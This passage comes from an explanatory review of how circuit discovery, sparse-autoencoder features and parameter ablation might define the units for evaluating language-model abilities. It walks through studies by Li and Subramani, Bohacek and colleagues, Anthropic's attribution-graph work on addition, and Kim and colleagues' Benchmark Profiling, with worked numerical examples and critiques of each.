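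High reuse could still be unimportant if the model works equally well without those parts. Li and Subramani therefore set the consensus circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other inputs. Removing any large part of a model does some damage, so they also removed a random control set with the same number and types of parts, drawn from outside the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

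Suppose the intact model gets 90% of additions right, and its accuracy falls to 65% without the control set and to 20% without the circuit. Necessity is then (65 − 20) / 90 = 0.5.

The specificity gap compares circuits from different tasks:

specificity gap = accuracy drop from removing the task's own circuit − average drop from removing each other task's circuit

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 70 points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by 68, 72, 69, 66 and 70 points. Those five drops average 69 points, a gap of only 1 point, so the "addition circuit" matters barely more to addition than the other circuits do. If removing each of the others had lowered accuracy by 10 points, the gap would be 60 points.

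### Stable components, specific neurons

These are the main results with EAP-IG:

| Measure | Component circuits | Neuron circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Component circuits are stable across examples of a task, but removing another task's circuit reduces performance on the task almost exactly as much as removing its own. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but the neurons that recur across examples make up very little of each example's circuit.

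The contrast held when Li and Subramani varied their method. They repeated the experiment with RelP, an attribution method that calculates gradients differently. RelP often selected different parts, but reuse was again high for components (78.4%) and low for neurons (4.5%), with specificity gaps of 5.4 points for components and 26.8 for neurons. With EAP-IG, replacing activations with their averages instead of zero gave gaps of 1.6 and 36.1 points, respectively.

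The component circuits lack specificity because they contain mostly the same MLP blocks. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks make up over 90% of the circuits, and some pairs of tasks have identical circuits. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks perform general functions, such as storing knowledge and converting tokens into a usable form. A single block may also hold many unrelated features, so two tasks could share a block without sharing any computation within it.

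The size of the circuits probably exaggerates the contrast. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its typical component circuit contains more than 20 of them. Removing such a circuit switches off most of the model's neurons, and the model could do few tasks without them. The neuron circuits for the same model average 2,242 neurons, or about 1% of the total. The two experiments therefore differ in both how much of the model they remove and how finely they divide it. Gemma also has too few MLP blocks left over to build a properly matched control set, so its necessity figures are weaker evidence.

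Li and Subramani's results for other circuit sizes support this concern to some extent. With only the top 1% of components (three to twelve of them), the addition circuit was specific in most models. With the top 30% of neurons, the specificity gap for neuron circuits fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. But size doesn't fully explain the results, because component circuits were mostly unspecific from 5% upwards and neuron reuse stayed low at every size.

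The reuse figure for neurons also understates what Li and Subramani found. Only a small core of neurons recurs across at least half of a task's examples, but removing that core badly damages performance on most of the tasks. Removing a task's own core also does far more damage than removing another task's core. An evaluator might reasonably treat the core as a unit, although it would be a very incomplete description of how the model solves any particular example.

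### The exceptions

Li and Subramani also divided each pair of component circuits into shared parts and parts exclusive to one circuit, counting only parts that appeared in every per-input circuit. In five of the six tasks, removing the shared parts did the most damage, and the exclusive parts were no more specific than the whole circuit. For addition, however, removing the exclusive parts eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy, compared with 25% on the other tasks. A component-level unit can therefore be fairly specific, but one task in six isn't a good basis for expecting this elsewhere.

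IOI, the standard example of a circuit, was an exception in the other direction, because removing its consensus neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. An experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Li and Subramani used features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few learned directions, instead of neurons. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples had no effect on accuracy, but removing each example's own highest-scoring features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the template shared by the dataset's near-identical sentences, and that the features which pick out the name vary from one example to the next.

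Feature circuits otherwise behaved much like neuron circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, while reuse for component circuits was at least 91% on every task. The specificity gaps for features and neurons were almost equal, at 28.3% and 29.7% of the intact model's accuracy. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, which would make them easier to study. These preliminary results from one model give no sign that switching to features solves the problem.

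Li and Subramani did not test models above 4 billion parameters, or tasks that require a long answer or several steps. They say that a larger model might have room for circuits that are both stable and specific. The results provide little evidence about how today's strongest models write software or prove theorems.

### Shared parts as useful reuse

Treating low specificity as a failure assumes that each task should have its own mechanism. Li and Subramani consider the opposite view, that models learn general routines during training and apply them to many tasks. For instance, a model could use the same routine to retrieve the relevant name, number or answer option from its context.

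They found some evidence for this in Llama 3.2 3B, where all six tasks share 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern that probably doesn't move much information. Another seems to attend to whatever the task is about, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems, 47% on the true and false values in logic problems, and 47% on the names in IOI sentences.

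If this interpretation is right, "finding the relevant tokens" might be a better unit than "addition" or "logic". But the evidence so far is thin, because Li and Subramani did not analyse the 14 MLP blocks, and attention patterns alone don't show what a head contributes. A useful unit would also have to explain failures, so a model with a weak retrieval routine should do worse on every task that needs it.

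An earlier paper, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), made a stronger claim about reuse. It compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium. A Colored Objects prompt lists, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. Of the 32 heads in the circuits, 25 (78%) were the same, although the two tasks look unrelated. In both, some heads detect a repeated word, and others use this signal to choose which word to copy. The repetition marks the name to avoid in IOI, but the object whose colour the model needs in Colored Objects. The paper took this as evidence that models may use a fairly small number of general algorithms.

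Li and Subramani object that such studies don't distinguish between a shared algorithm and parts that every task needs. They found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, which have no obvious algorithm in common. That finding makes the 78% figure much weaker evidence on its own. Merullo and colleagues anticipated the objection and noted that the circuit for another task, choosing a later year, shared essentially no heads with the IOI circuit. Their method also considers only attention heads, while most of the parts shared by all six of Li and Subramani's tasks in Llama were MLP blocks.

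Merullo and colleagues also have better evidence than the overlap. GPT-2 Medium gets only 49.6% of Colored Objects questions right, usually because it copies the wrong colour from the list. The three heads that suppress the wrong name in IOI are active in this task but give no useful signal. The researchers forced these heads to attend to the wrong colours. They did the same with a fourth head, which makes the model less likely to output whatever the head attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The copying heads also paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. The experiment shows that the suppression and copying heads can work together in much the same way in both tasks, which an overlap figure can't establish. It doesn't show that the model could have corrected itself, because the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong.

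Another way to test for a shared mechanism is to run one task's circuit on the other task. Hanna and colleagues did this and found that moderate overlap predicted the result poorly. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other *gems*") had an overlap of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. Two versions of a task about choosing larger numbers had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each circuit worked well on the other version.

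A successful transfer may only reflect a shared answer format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports partial reuse between two tasks but notes that both require a yes-or-no answer, so the shared parts might only handle the answer. The same could be true of the colour questions and ARC, which are both multiple choice. Comparing circuits for the same question with different answer formats would help to show whether the shared parts do more than handle the answer.

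### The category comes first

To find a circuit, researchers first name a behaviour, then collect examples of it and average the attribution scores over them. The result is a single circuit named after the behaviour. The usual procedure has no step that could reveal whether the examples belong together. An evaluator who hoped to replace categories such as "logic" with units found inside the model would therefore get a circuit whose boundaries come from the original category.

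The choice of corrupted inputs has a similar effect. Suppose the agency with its eligibility rules wants to find a model's "eligibility circuit". Researchers might pair each application with a copy in which the income is over the limit. The parts that read the form or find the right rule would behave much the same on both versions and get low scores, so the circuit would mostly reflect how the model compares incomes. If they changed the applicant's address instead, they might find different parts and still call them the "eligibility circuit". Mueller and colleagues similarly point out that if the corrupted input in IOI replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name.

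*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests how easily a made-up category can produce a circuit. It mixes addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and runs EAP-IG on the mixture in Llama 3.1 8B. The two tasks seem to use different mechanisms, because the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box questions and the box circuit had only 0.12 on addition. But the mixture produced one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. This circuit was as good as or better than the separate circuits, and 98% of its edges appeared in at least one of them. An arbitrary category can therefore have a faithful circuit even when its tasks seem to use different mechanisms.

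The earlier experiments on task variants show that a real category can also contain a mixture. They covered 32 variants of four tasks, which differed in details such as the number of people in an IOI sentence or the position of the box being asked about. Each variant's circuit also explained the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs across three models. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits explained the other variant, and in 7 pairs neither did. The one-way results are ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may only overlap. Still, some differences were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

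*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar limit for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. The circuits carried over well to one new set of prompts, but they often failed when both the prompts and the expected answers changed, even though the full models could still do the task. An evaluator who knew only the circuit would have underestimated what the model could do.

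Circuits are still useful despite this circularity, since researchers have to start from some description of what they want to explain. But a faithful circuit is weak evidence that the original category was a good one. Better evidence comes from tests that the category could fail, such as running the circuit on a new variant of the task or removing another task's circuit.

The paper that reports the mixture experiment proposes grouping the examples before looking for circuits. Its method records which edges matter for each example, clusters examples with similar patterns, and finds a separate circuit for each group. On mixtures of different tasks, every group contained examples from only one task, although the clustering algorithm had no task labels. Within a task, the algorithm also separated the variants in all 7 of the clearest pairs. For the other pairs of variants, the groups' circuits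 were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

This reduces the influence of the original category without removing it. People still choose the initial examples and the corrupted inputs, and in the tests within a task the researchers also told the algorithm how many groups to find. Someone then has to work out what the examples in each group have in common, which may not be anything a person would recognise as an ability. There is also no established way to assign a new example to a group, so an evaluator might know that a model has three mechanisms for a task but not which one it will use on the next item.

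## Features learned from a model's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns recurring patterns, called features, in a model's activations on large amounts of ordinary text. Unlike the search for a circuit, this doesn't start from a task that someone has named. People work out what each feature stands for after it has been learned. An evaluator could then measure how well a model does on items that involve "dates" or "adding a 6 to a 9" without having picked those categories beforehand.

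### From neurons to features

Single neurons would be simpler to use, but many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is *superposition*: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and three concepts produce these activations:

- "rain": (1, 0)
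- "money": (0, 1)
- "Tuesday": (0.7, 0.7)

The first neuron responds to both rain and Tuesday, so it would be a bad unit for measuring either. The two neurons' activations together are more informative, but a reading of (0.7, 0.7) could still mean either Tuesday or rain and money both weakly present. If most texts involve only a few concepts, Tuesday is the better guess.

An SAE builds this preference into its training. Its encoder turns the activations x into a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

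f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the rebuilt activations x̂. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and is weighted by λ. In the example, "Tuesday" at strength 1 rebuilds (0.7, 0.7) perfectly, and so do "rain" and "money" together at strength 0.7 each. The penalty is λ × 1 for "Tuesday" and λ × 1.4 for "rain" and "money", so minimizing the loss favors "Tuesday". Some versions replace the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active.

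The SAE's full set of features is called its dictionary and may have thousands or millions of entries. Training doesn't label the features, so another language model usually reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a label for it.

### Scores per concept

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use these features, which they call concepts, to break up benchmark scores. They run each item through the model and record how active each concept is, averaged over the item's tokens. A concept's score is then the model's average mark, with more weight on items where the concept is more active:

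concept score = Σ (mark × activation) / Σ activation

Suppose a benchmark has three items, and the model gets the last two right:

| Item | Mark | Activation of "dates" | Activation of "addition" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

The benchmark score is 67%. The score is 20% for "dates" and 90% for "addition."

Coverage is a separate number, equal to a concept's total activation in the benchmark divided by the average total for all concepts, so 1 means average coverage. Bohacek and colleagues average coverage and score over a set of benchmarks, giving each benchmark equal weight. A *benchmark gap* is a concept with very low coverage. Finding one does not show whether the model would do well on that concept. A *model gap* is a concept with a very low score.

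The main results are for Llama 3.1 8B on ten benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, and ethics and bias, with a dictionary of more than 45,000 concepts. Coverage was very uneven. English Premier League football was one of the most heavily covered concepts, while 314 concepts were missing altogether. The missing concepts included an assistant explaining why it needs more information, and "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements", which would matter to the agency with its eligibility rules.

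Individual benchmarks naturally miss many concepts, since a mathematics test doesn't need to cover football. Bohacek and colleagues therefore asked a language model which missing concepts seemed relevant to each benchmark's purpose. One such concept, missing from the reasoning benchmark AGI Eval, was "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence". In a further analysis, the coding benchmark SWE-bench had very low coverage of compilation and computer security. None of the twelve software projects behind SWE-bench is a compiler or a security tool, which is consistent with this finding.

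The model gaps are harder to interpret. Llama scored best on concepts such as looping through sequences in programming, and worst on ones such as politely rejecting inappropriate requests, cooking times, and checking for palindromes. None of the ten benchmarks is a programming test, so the high score means only that Llama did well on items where the programming concept was active. Similarly, the low score for rejecting requests doesn't show how often Llama refuses when it should. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that an active concept is not a capability, and that a concept may score badly because it is active on the hardest items. The method also found known weaknesses, such as reasoning about time and letters, which they take as support for it. But with 45,000 labels, some of the lowest scores were likely to match a known weakness.

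The scores varied little when Bohacek and colleagues dropped a random 20% of items in each of 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.014 for concept scores and 0.025 for coverage. They also repeated the analysis with the activations and SAE of Gemma 2 2B in place of Llama's own. The distributions and themes were similar, although individual concepts did not match one to one. This helps evaluators whose model has no SAE, but it weakens the claim that the scores reflect Llama's own representations. If another model's features do nearly as well, the features may mostly be sorting items by topic. The method also doesn't test whether changing a feature changes the model's answer, so its concepts are not yet mechanistically defined units.

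### A unit smaller than arithmetic

Researchers at Anthropic did run such interventions in a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which uses a *transcoder*. This relative of the SAE predicts an MLP block's output from its input, so the transcoder's features can stand in for the block's computation. These features scored considerably better than neurons on automated tests of interpretability.

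For a single prompt, the researchers then draw an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt and the possible outputs, and its edges show how much each node contributes to the next. The graph for "36+59=" has three main pathways:

- A low-precision pathway estimates the size of the sum from the rough sizes of the two numbers.
- A medium-precision pathway narrows this down, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 and for a sum near 92.
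- A last-digit pathway detects a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and a feature for that pair activates another for "the sum ends in 5".

Together they produce 95. The feature for a 6 and a 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and there is a mathematical reason to expect such an intermediate step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose one feature had to detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two digits. It would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The combined inputs for those two problems equal the combined inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature would also be active for at least one of these, although their sums are 4 and 6.

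To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activation of one group of features at a time. Reversing the features for the final 6 suppressed the last-digit pathway but left the size estimates mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Reversing the rough-size features had the opposite effect. These results support the separation between the pathways, but the last digits of the answers fit less consistently. The 8 in 98 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but reversing the features for the final 9 produced 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

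The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found it active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the model predicted 1998. A fault in this step could therefore cause errors in both sums and citations, which a benchmark would probably put under different headings. Asking the model wouldn't reveal the step, because when Claude was asked how it had done a sum, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

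The graph leaves out a good deal of the computation:

- It takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how the model knew which numbers to look at.
- The transcoder is imperfect. Its average reconstruction error on Haiku was 21.7%, and the graphs represent the missing part as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret.
- The researchers prune each graph to make it readable. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained.
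- They group similar features by hand, and leave out necessary but unsurprising ones such as "this is a math problem".

The percentages describe the method in general, so they don't give the share missing from the addition graph. In a wider test, one feature's influence on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

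Addition is also unusually easy to check, because the researchers could plot a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Before doing so, they thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", when it actually meant "a 6 plus a 9". Ameisen and colleagues expect such mistakes to be worse for less tidy subjects, such as the many kinds of refusal. The labels in Competency Gaps also come from example texts, and a label such as "maintaining professional boundaries" can't be checked against every possible case.

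### Whether features are natural units

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find the true parts of a model's representations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call units *canonical* if they are unique, complete, and atomic (having no smaller parts). They tested SAEs of different sizes in two ways.

*Stitching* tests whether an SAE is complete by adding a feature to it from a larger SAE. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller SAE was missing something. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so the researchers swap the overlapping features instead. Leask and colleagues used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features. They found 657 features in the 1,536-feature SAE with no close counterpart in the 768-feature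 one, including one for the phrase "make sure". Reconstruction kept improving up to the largest size, so the dictionary was not evidently complete at any size.

The other test uses a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained to rebuild each of another SAE's feature directions from a few simpler ones. For example, it split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. To check whether the parts made sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and had it pick the matching feature from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

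The sparsity penalty helps explain why features combine. If "blue" is (1, 0) and "square" is (0, 1), a blue square is (1, 1), and representing it with both features gives a penalty of λ × 2. With a single "blue square" feature in the direction (0.7, 0.7), the penalty is only about λ × 1.4. So the penalty that correctly favoured Tuesday over rain and money would also favour "blue square", even if the model always treats colour and shape separately. Larger dictionaries have room for more of these combinations.

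The evidence against completeness is strong for these SAEs. The evidence against atomicity is somewhat weaker, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the feature directions, and because the model may still use a direction as a whole even if it can be split into sensible parts. A more direct test would be to change only the "Germany" part of the Einstein feature and check whether only answers about Germany change.

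### Comparison with random features

Features might look meaningful even if the SAE had learned very little. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested this on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

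No one knows the true features of a real language model, so for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- *Frozen decoder*: the feature directions are random and never change.
- *Frozen encoder*: the patterns that activate each feature are random, and only the thresholds and the decoder can learn.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the directions start out random and can move only a limited distance.

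The best handicapped versions scored close to ordinary SAEs on the usual tests. They scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, on how well a written label predicts when a feature is active, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 on how well a single feature identifies a concept such as sentiment. On editing one fact, such as a city's country, without disturbing others, they scored 0.73 compared with 0.72.

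The soft-frozen version can still learn a lot, so these results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they may seem. Its directions can turn by up to 37 degrees, whereas two random directions in a space this large are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. Fully frozen versions did clearly worse on some tests. In one comparison, they accounted for about 60% of the variance, against 85% for the ordinary SAE, and on fact editing they mostly scored around 0.6. But even a fully frozen decoder could match an ordinary SAE at identifying concepts, perhaps because one of 73,728 features can correlate with a concept such as sentiment by chance.

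Korznikov and colleagues say they are critiquing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. They did not test transcoders, so their results don't directly apply to the addition graph. The results do matter for Competency Gaps, which is appealing partly because its labels are readable. Repeating the Competency Gaps analysis with a frozen SAE would show how much the concept scores depend on what the SAE has learned.

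### Atomic interpretable units

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that researchers have collected many tests for SAEs without first deciding what a good dictionary is for. Their answer is that it should provide *atomic interpretable units*, basic elements that a person can use to explain what a model is doing. Ideally, each concept has exactly one feature and each feature stands for one concept. They derive five criteria from this aim:

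- No two features stand for the same concept.
- The dictionary covers every relevant concept.
- Each feature stands for only one concept.
- Every feature is active at least sometimes.
- Only a few features are active on any one input, since nobody could follow an explanation with a thousand parts.

Most tests give every feature equal weight, although some features are far more active than others. Zhang and Wang therefore measure a feature's *dominance*, which is its average share of the total activation. They divide each dictionary into quarters by dominance and test features from every quarter. Using a feature's label, a language model ranks three texts by how strongly they activate the feature. Guessing would give the right order one time in six.

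Across more than 600 SAEs, the model ranked the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, and two of the seven SAE types showed no significant difference, but errors about dominant features distort more of an explanation. In the median SAE, a feature in the top quarter also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature.

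Near-duplicate features can be hard to spot because they may be active on different tokens. In one SAE, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were active together on only seven tokens, but adding either one to the model's activations changed its output in almost the same way. A method that scores each feature separately would give them two scores, which an evaluator might take for two abilities. Any difference between the scores could come from the sentences in which each feature is active.

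The ideal of one feature per concept also depends on what counts as one concept. Zhang and Wang say that the list of concepts has to be fixed at a chosen level of detail, and that nobody can observe the complete list for a real language model. So even this framework doesn't lead to a single correct dictionary.

### Useful without being unique

Leask and colleagues conclude that an SAE can be useful without finding canonical units, and that researchers should try several sizes and choose the one that suits their task. This is reasonable, because someone looking for gaps in a benchmark needs features that sort texts sensibly. The SWE-bench result would be useful even if another SAE divided up computer security differently.

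The best size depends on the purpose because larger dictionaries have costs as well as benefits. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature was active on them too. In SAEs with about 65,000 features, it was active on 92–94% of the new texts on average. With a million features, this fell to 85–87%. Some features with very clear labels did much worse: of 1,347 such features in one large SAE, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts. Human raters found most of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from the originals, so bad writing doesn't explain the failures. (The study left out rare features and those that need a long context, so these figures may not hold for the rest of the dictionary.)

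An evaluator using the million-feature SAE could therefore get a precise label, such as "cooking times", but a score that leaves out some of the relevant items. A smaller dictionary might have only a "dates and numbers" feature, but one that activates on those items more reliably. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar problem with twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during". No single feature was active on all twelve, and features became less general as the dictionary grew.

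The reply works less well for claims about what a model can do. A model gap that appears with one dictionary but disappears with another of a different size is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. Bohacek and colleagues found agreement between two dictionaries only at the level of themes, so their results support statements about themes better than statements about single concepts. Although the feature circuits described earlier were fairly specific to a task, they also varied a great deal between examples of that task.

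Suppose the agency finds a feature labelled "income limits" and a low score for it. Before concluding that the model handles income limits badly, the agency should check that the feature is also active on applications that state the limit in other words, and that the low score isn't due to unusually hard applications. It should also test whether suppressing the feature changes decisions that depend on income but not other decisions. If the feature passes these checks, the agency can use it as a unit for this purpose, even if another SAE would split it into two features.

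## Removing parameters to test what a benchmark measures

Switching off part of a model can also provide evidence about what a benchmark measures. If a model loses most of its ability to calculate but its score on a mathematics benchmark barely changes, the benchmark probably measures something else. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) use this reasoning in *Benchmark Profiling* to check ten well-known benchmarks against their labels. They change a model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set in training that stay the same for every input. Most of the ablations described so far changed activations, which differ from one input to the next.

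### Ten abilities and ten damaged models

The method has three phases. In the first, Kim and colleagues drew on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence to choose ten abilities. Seven are kinds of reasoning: analogical, deductive, inductive, quantitative, spatial, temporal, and commonsense and causal (counted as one). The other three are contextual recall (finding details in a passage), long-term knowledge, and understanding semantic relationships, such as who manages whom. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 2,000 four-option diagnostic questions for each ability. An inductive question might be "Which letter comes next in A, C, E, G?"

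The second phase looks for the parameters behind each ability. Every parameter gets an importance score:

importance of θⱼ = |θⱼ × ∂L/∂θⱼ|

Here θⱼ is the parameter's value and L is the loss, a measure of the model's error on one set of diagnostic questions. Setting a parameter to zero changes it by its whole value, so multiplying that value by the gradient ∂L/∂θⱼ estimates the effect on the loss. Edge attribution patching makes a similar estimate for activations. A parameter of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, while a parameter of 2 with a gradient of 0.001 scores 0.002 because the loss hardly depends on it. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly with the parameter, and it treats each parameter separately.

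Kim and colleagues trained the model on the diagnostic questions to get the gradients, then discarded the trained version. They set the top 1.024% of MLP parameters for one ability to zero in the original model, which is tens of millions of parameters in Llama 3.1 8B. Repeating this for each ability gave them ten damaged models. They had tried amounts from 0.001% to 4.096%, and say 1.024% was the smallest that had a clear effect specific to each ability.

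The researchers left the attention parameters alone because removing them did too much damage. One question was about a woman who walks for 5 minutes in each of her 8 working hours, 5 days a week. The intact model gave the right total, 200 minutes. After an MLP-only ablation, the model wrote a fluent solution with the wrong answer, 12,000 minutes. After an ablation that included attention, it wrote an endless loop of sums.

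In the third phase, the damaged models take the benchmarks, and each loss becomes an Ability Impact Score (AIS):

AIS = (original score − score after ablation) / (original score − chance score)

A value of 1 means the model falls to the level of guessing, 0 means no change, and a negative value means the ablation helped.

### What the GSM8K scores amount to

Llama's original accuracy on GSM8K was 0.773. Removing the parameters for contextual recall lowered it to 0.7354, and removing those for quantitative reasoning lowered it to 0.7422. The chance score is 0 because the model has to write the number itself:

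- Contextual recall: (0.773 − 0.7354) / 0.773 = 0.049
- Quantitative reasoning: (0.773 − 0.7422) / 0.773 = 0.040

Both losses are small, at 3.8 and 3.1 percentage points. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the two damaged models differ by nine correct answers. That difference is too small to show that the benchmark depends more on recalling a passage than on working with numbers.

The published figures are also inconsistent with each other. The paper's full table of scores gives 0.072 and 0.060 for the same two ablations. The mismatch is larger for Natural Questions Open (NQ-Open), which asks factual questions without supplying a passage. Its raw accuracies imply scores of 0.33 for contextual recall and 0.24 for quantitative reasoning, but the full table gives 0.088 and 0.070. Contextual recall has the higher score in every case, so the order of the scores may be more reliable than their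 sizes.

### Profiles that don't match the labels

Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities and that the labels describe them poorly. These are some of the scores from the full table for Llama:

| Benchmark | Abilities with the highest scores | Ability suggested by the label |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Long-term knowledge (0.091), semantic relationships (0.087) | Quantitative reasoning: 0.060, joint sixth of ten |
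| CommonsenseQA | Inductive (0.064) and spatial reasoning (0.056) | Commonsense reasoning: 0.026, joint last |
| LogiQA | Commonsense and temporal reasoning (both 0.033) | Deductive reasoning: 0.019, fifth |
| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | Quantitative (0.069) and deductive reasoning (0.068) | Deductive reasoning: 0.068, second |

The last row fits its label fairly well. LogiQA doesn't, but the agency with its eligibility rules shouldn't reject it as a test of logic on this basis. Guessing gives 25% accuracy on LogiQA, so the gap between 0.033 and 0.019 would be only about one percentage point even for a model with a perfect score.

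CommonsenseQA and NQ-Open both test knowledge, but their profiles are quite different. Inductive reasoning has the highest score on CommonsenseQA and the lowest on NQ-Open, where spatial and temporal reasoning score highest. Llama gets 77.1% on CommonsenseQA and only 17.9% on NQ-Open, a gap that Kim and colleagues link to the different mixtures of abilities. They acknowledge that CommonsenseQA is easier because it offers five options, whereas NQ-Open requires an exact answer. The profiles don't show how much of the gap would remain after accounting for format.

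Code benchmarks have the highest scores overall. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, all ten abilities score between 0.09 and 0.13. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that programming needs a broad range of skills. That may be true, but general damage would also produce a nearly flat profile, since one wrong symbol can make a program fail. HumanEval, the other code benchmark, provides better evidence that the ablations differ. Removing the parameters for semantic relationships gives a score of 0.33, while removing an equal number for deductive reasoning gives 0.05. The amount of damage alone can't explain this difference, although it is odd that deduction would matter least to writing programs.

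A few scores are negative. On LogiQA, accuracy rose when Kim and colleagues removed the parameters for long-term knowledge, semantic relationships or quantitative reasoning. They suggest that outside knowledge leads the model towards plausible answers that don't follow from the premises. They describe these gains as one to two percentage points, but the most negative score, −0.0098, can't correspond to more than 0.7 points. The negative scores on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, correspond to at most one extra correct answer in 1,250, and effects as small as these may not need an explanation.

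### Experts and other models

Kim and colleagues checked their diagnostic questions by asking ten people which of the ten abilities each question required. The paper calls these people experts. They were postgraduate students and early-career researchers aged 21 to 29, and each saw 50 questions. They chose the intended ability 92.2% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing, and the rate for individual abilities ranged from 74% to 100%.

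The result is good evidence that the questions look like tests of the intended abilities. People can recognise a question about deduction even if the model answers it in the same way as a question about time. They can also recognise one whose listed answer is wrong, as in one of the examples that Kim and colleagues gave o4-mini to imitate. In that example, Alice is Bob's mother and Bob is Charlie's teacher, but the listed answer is that Alice is Charlie's grandmother.

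Kim and colleagues also profiled Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and compared the three models' profiles on each benchmark with a measure called Jensen–Shannon similarity:

similarity = 1 − ½ [KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m)]

Here p and q are the two profiles, m is their average, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The similarities ranged from 0.53 to 0.89 and averaged 0.64. Since all were above 0.5, Kim and colleagues describe the profiles as broadly consistent.

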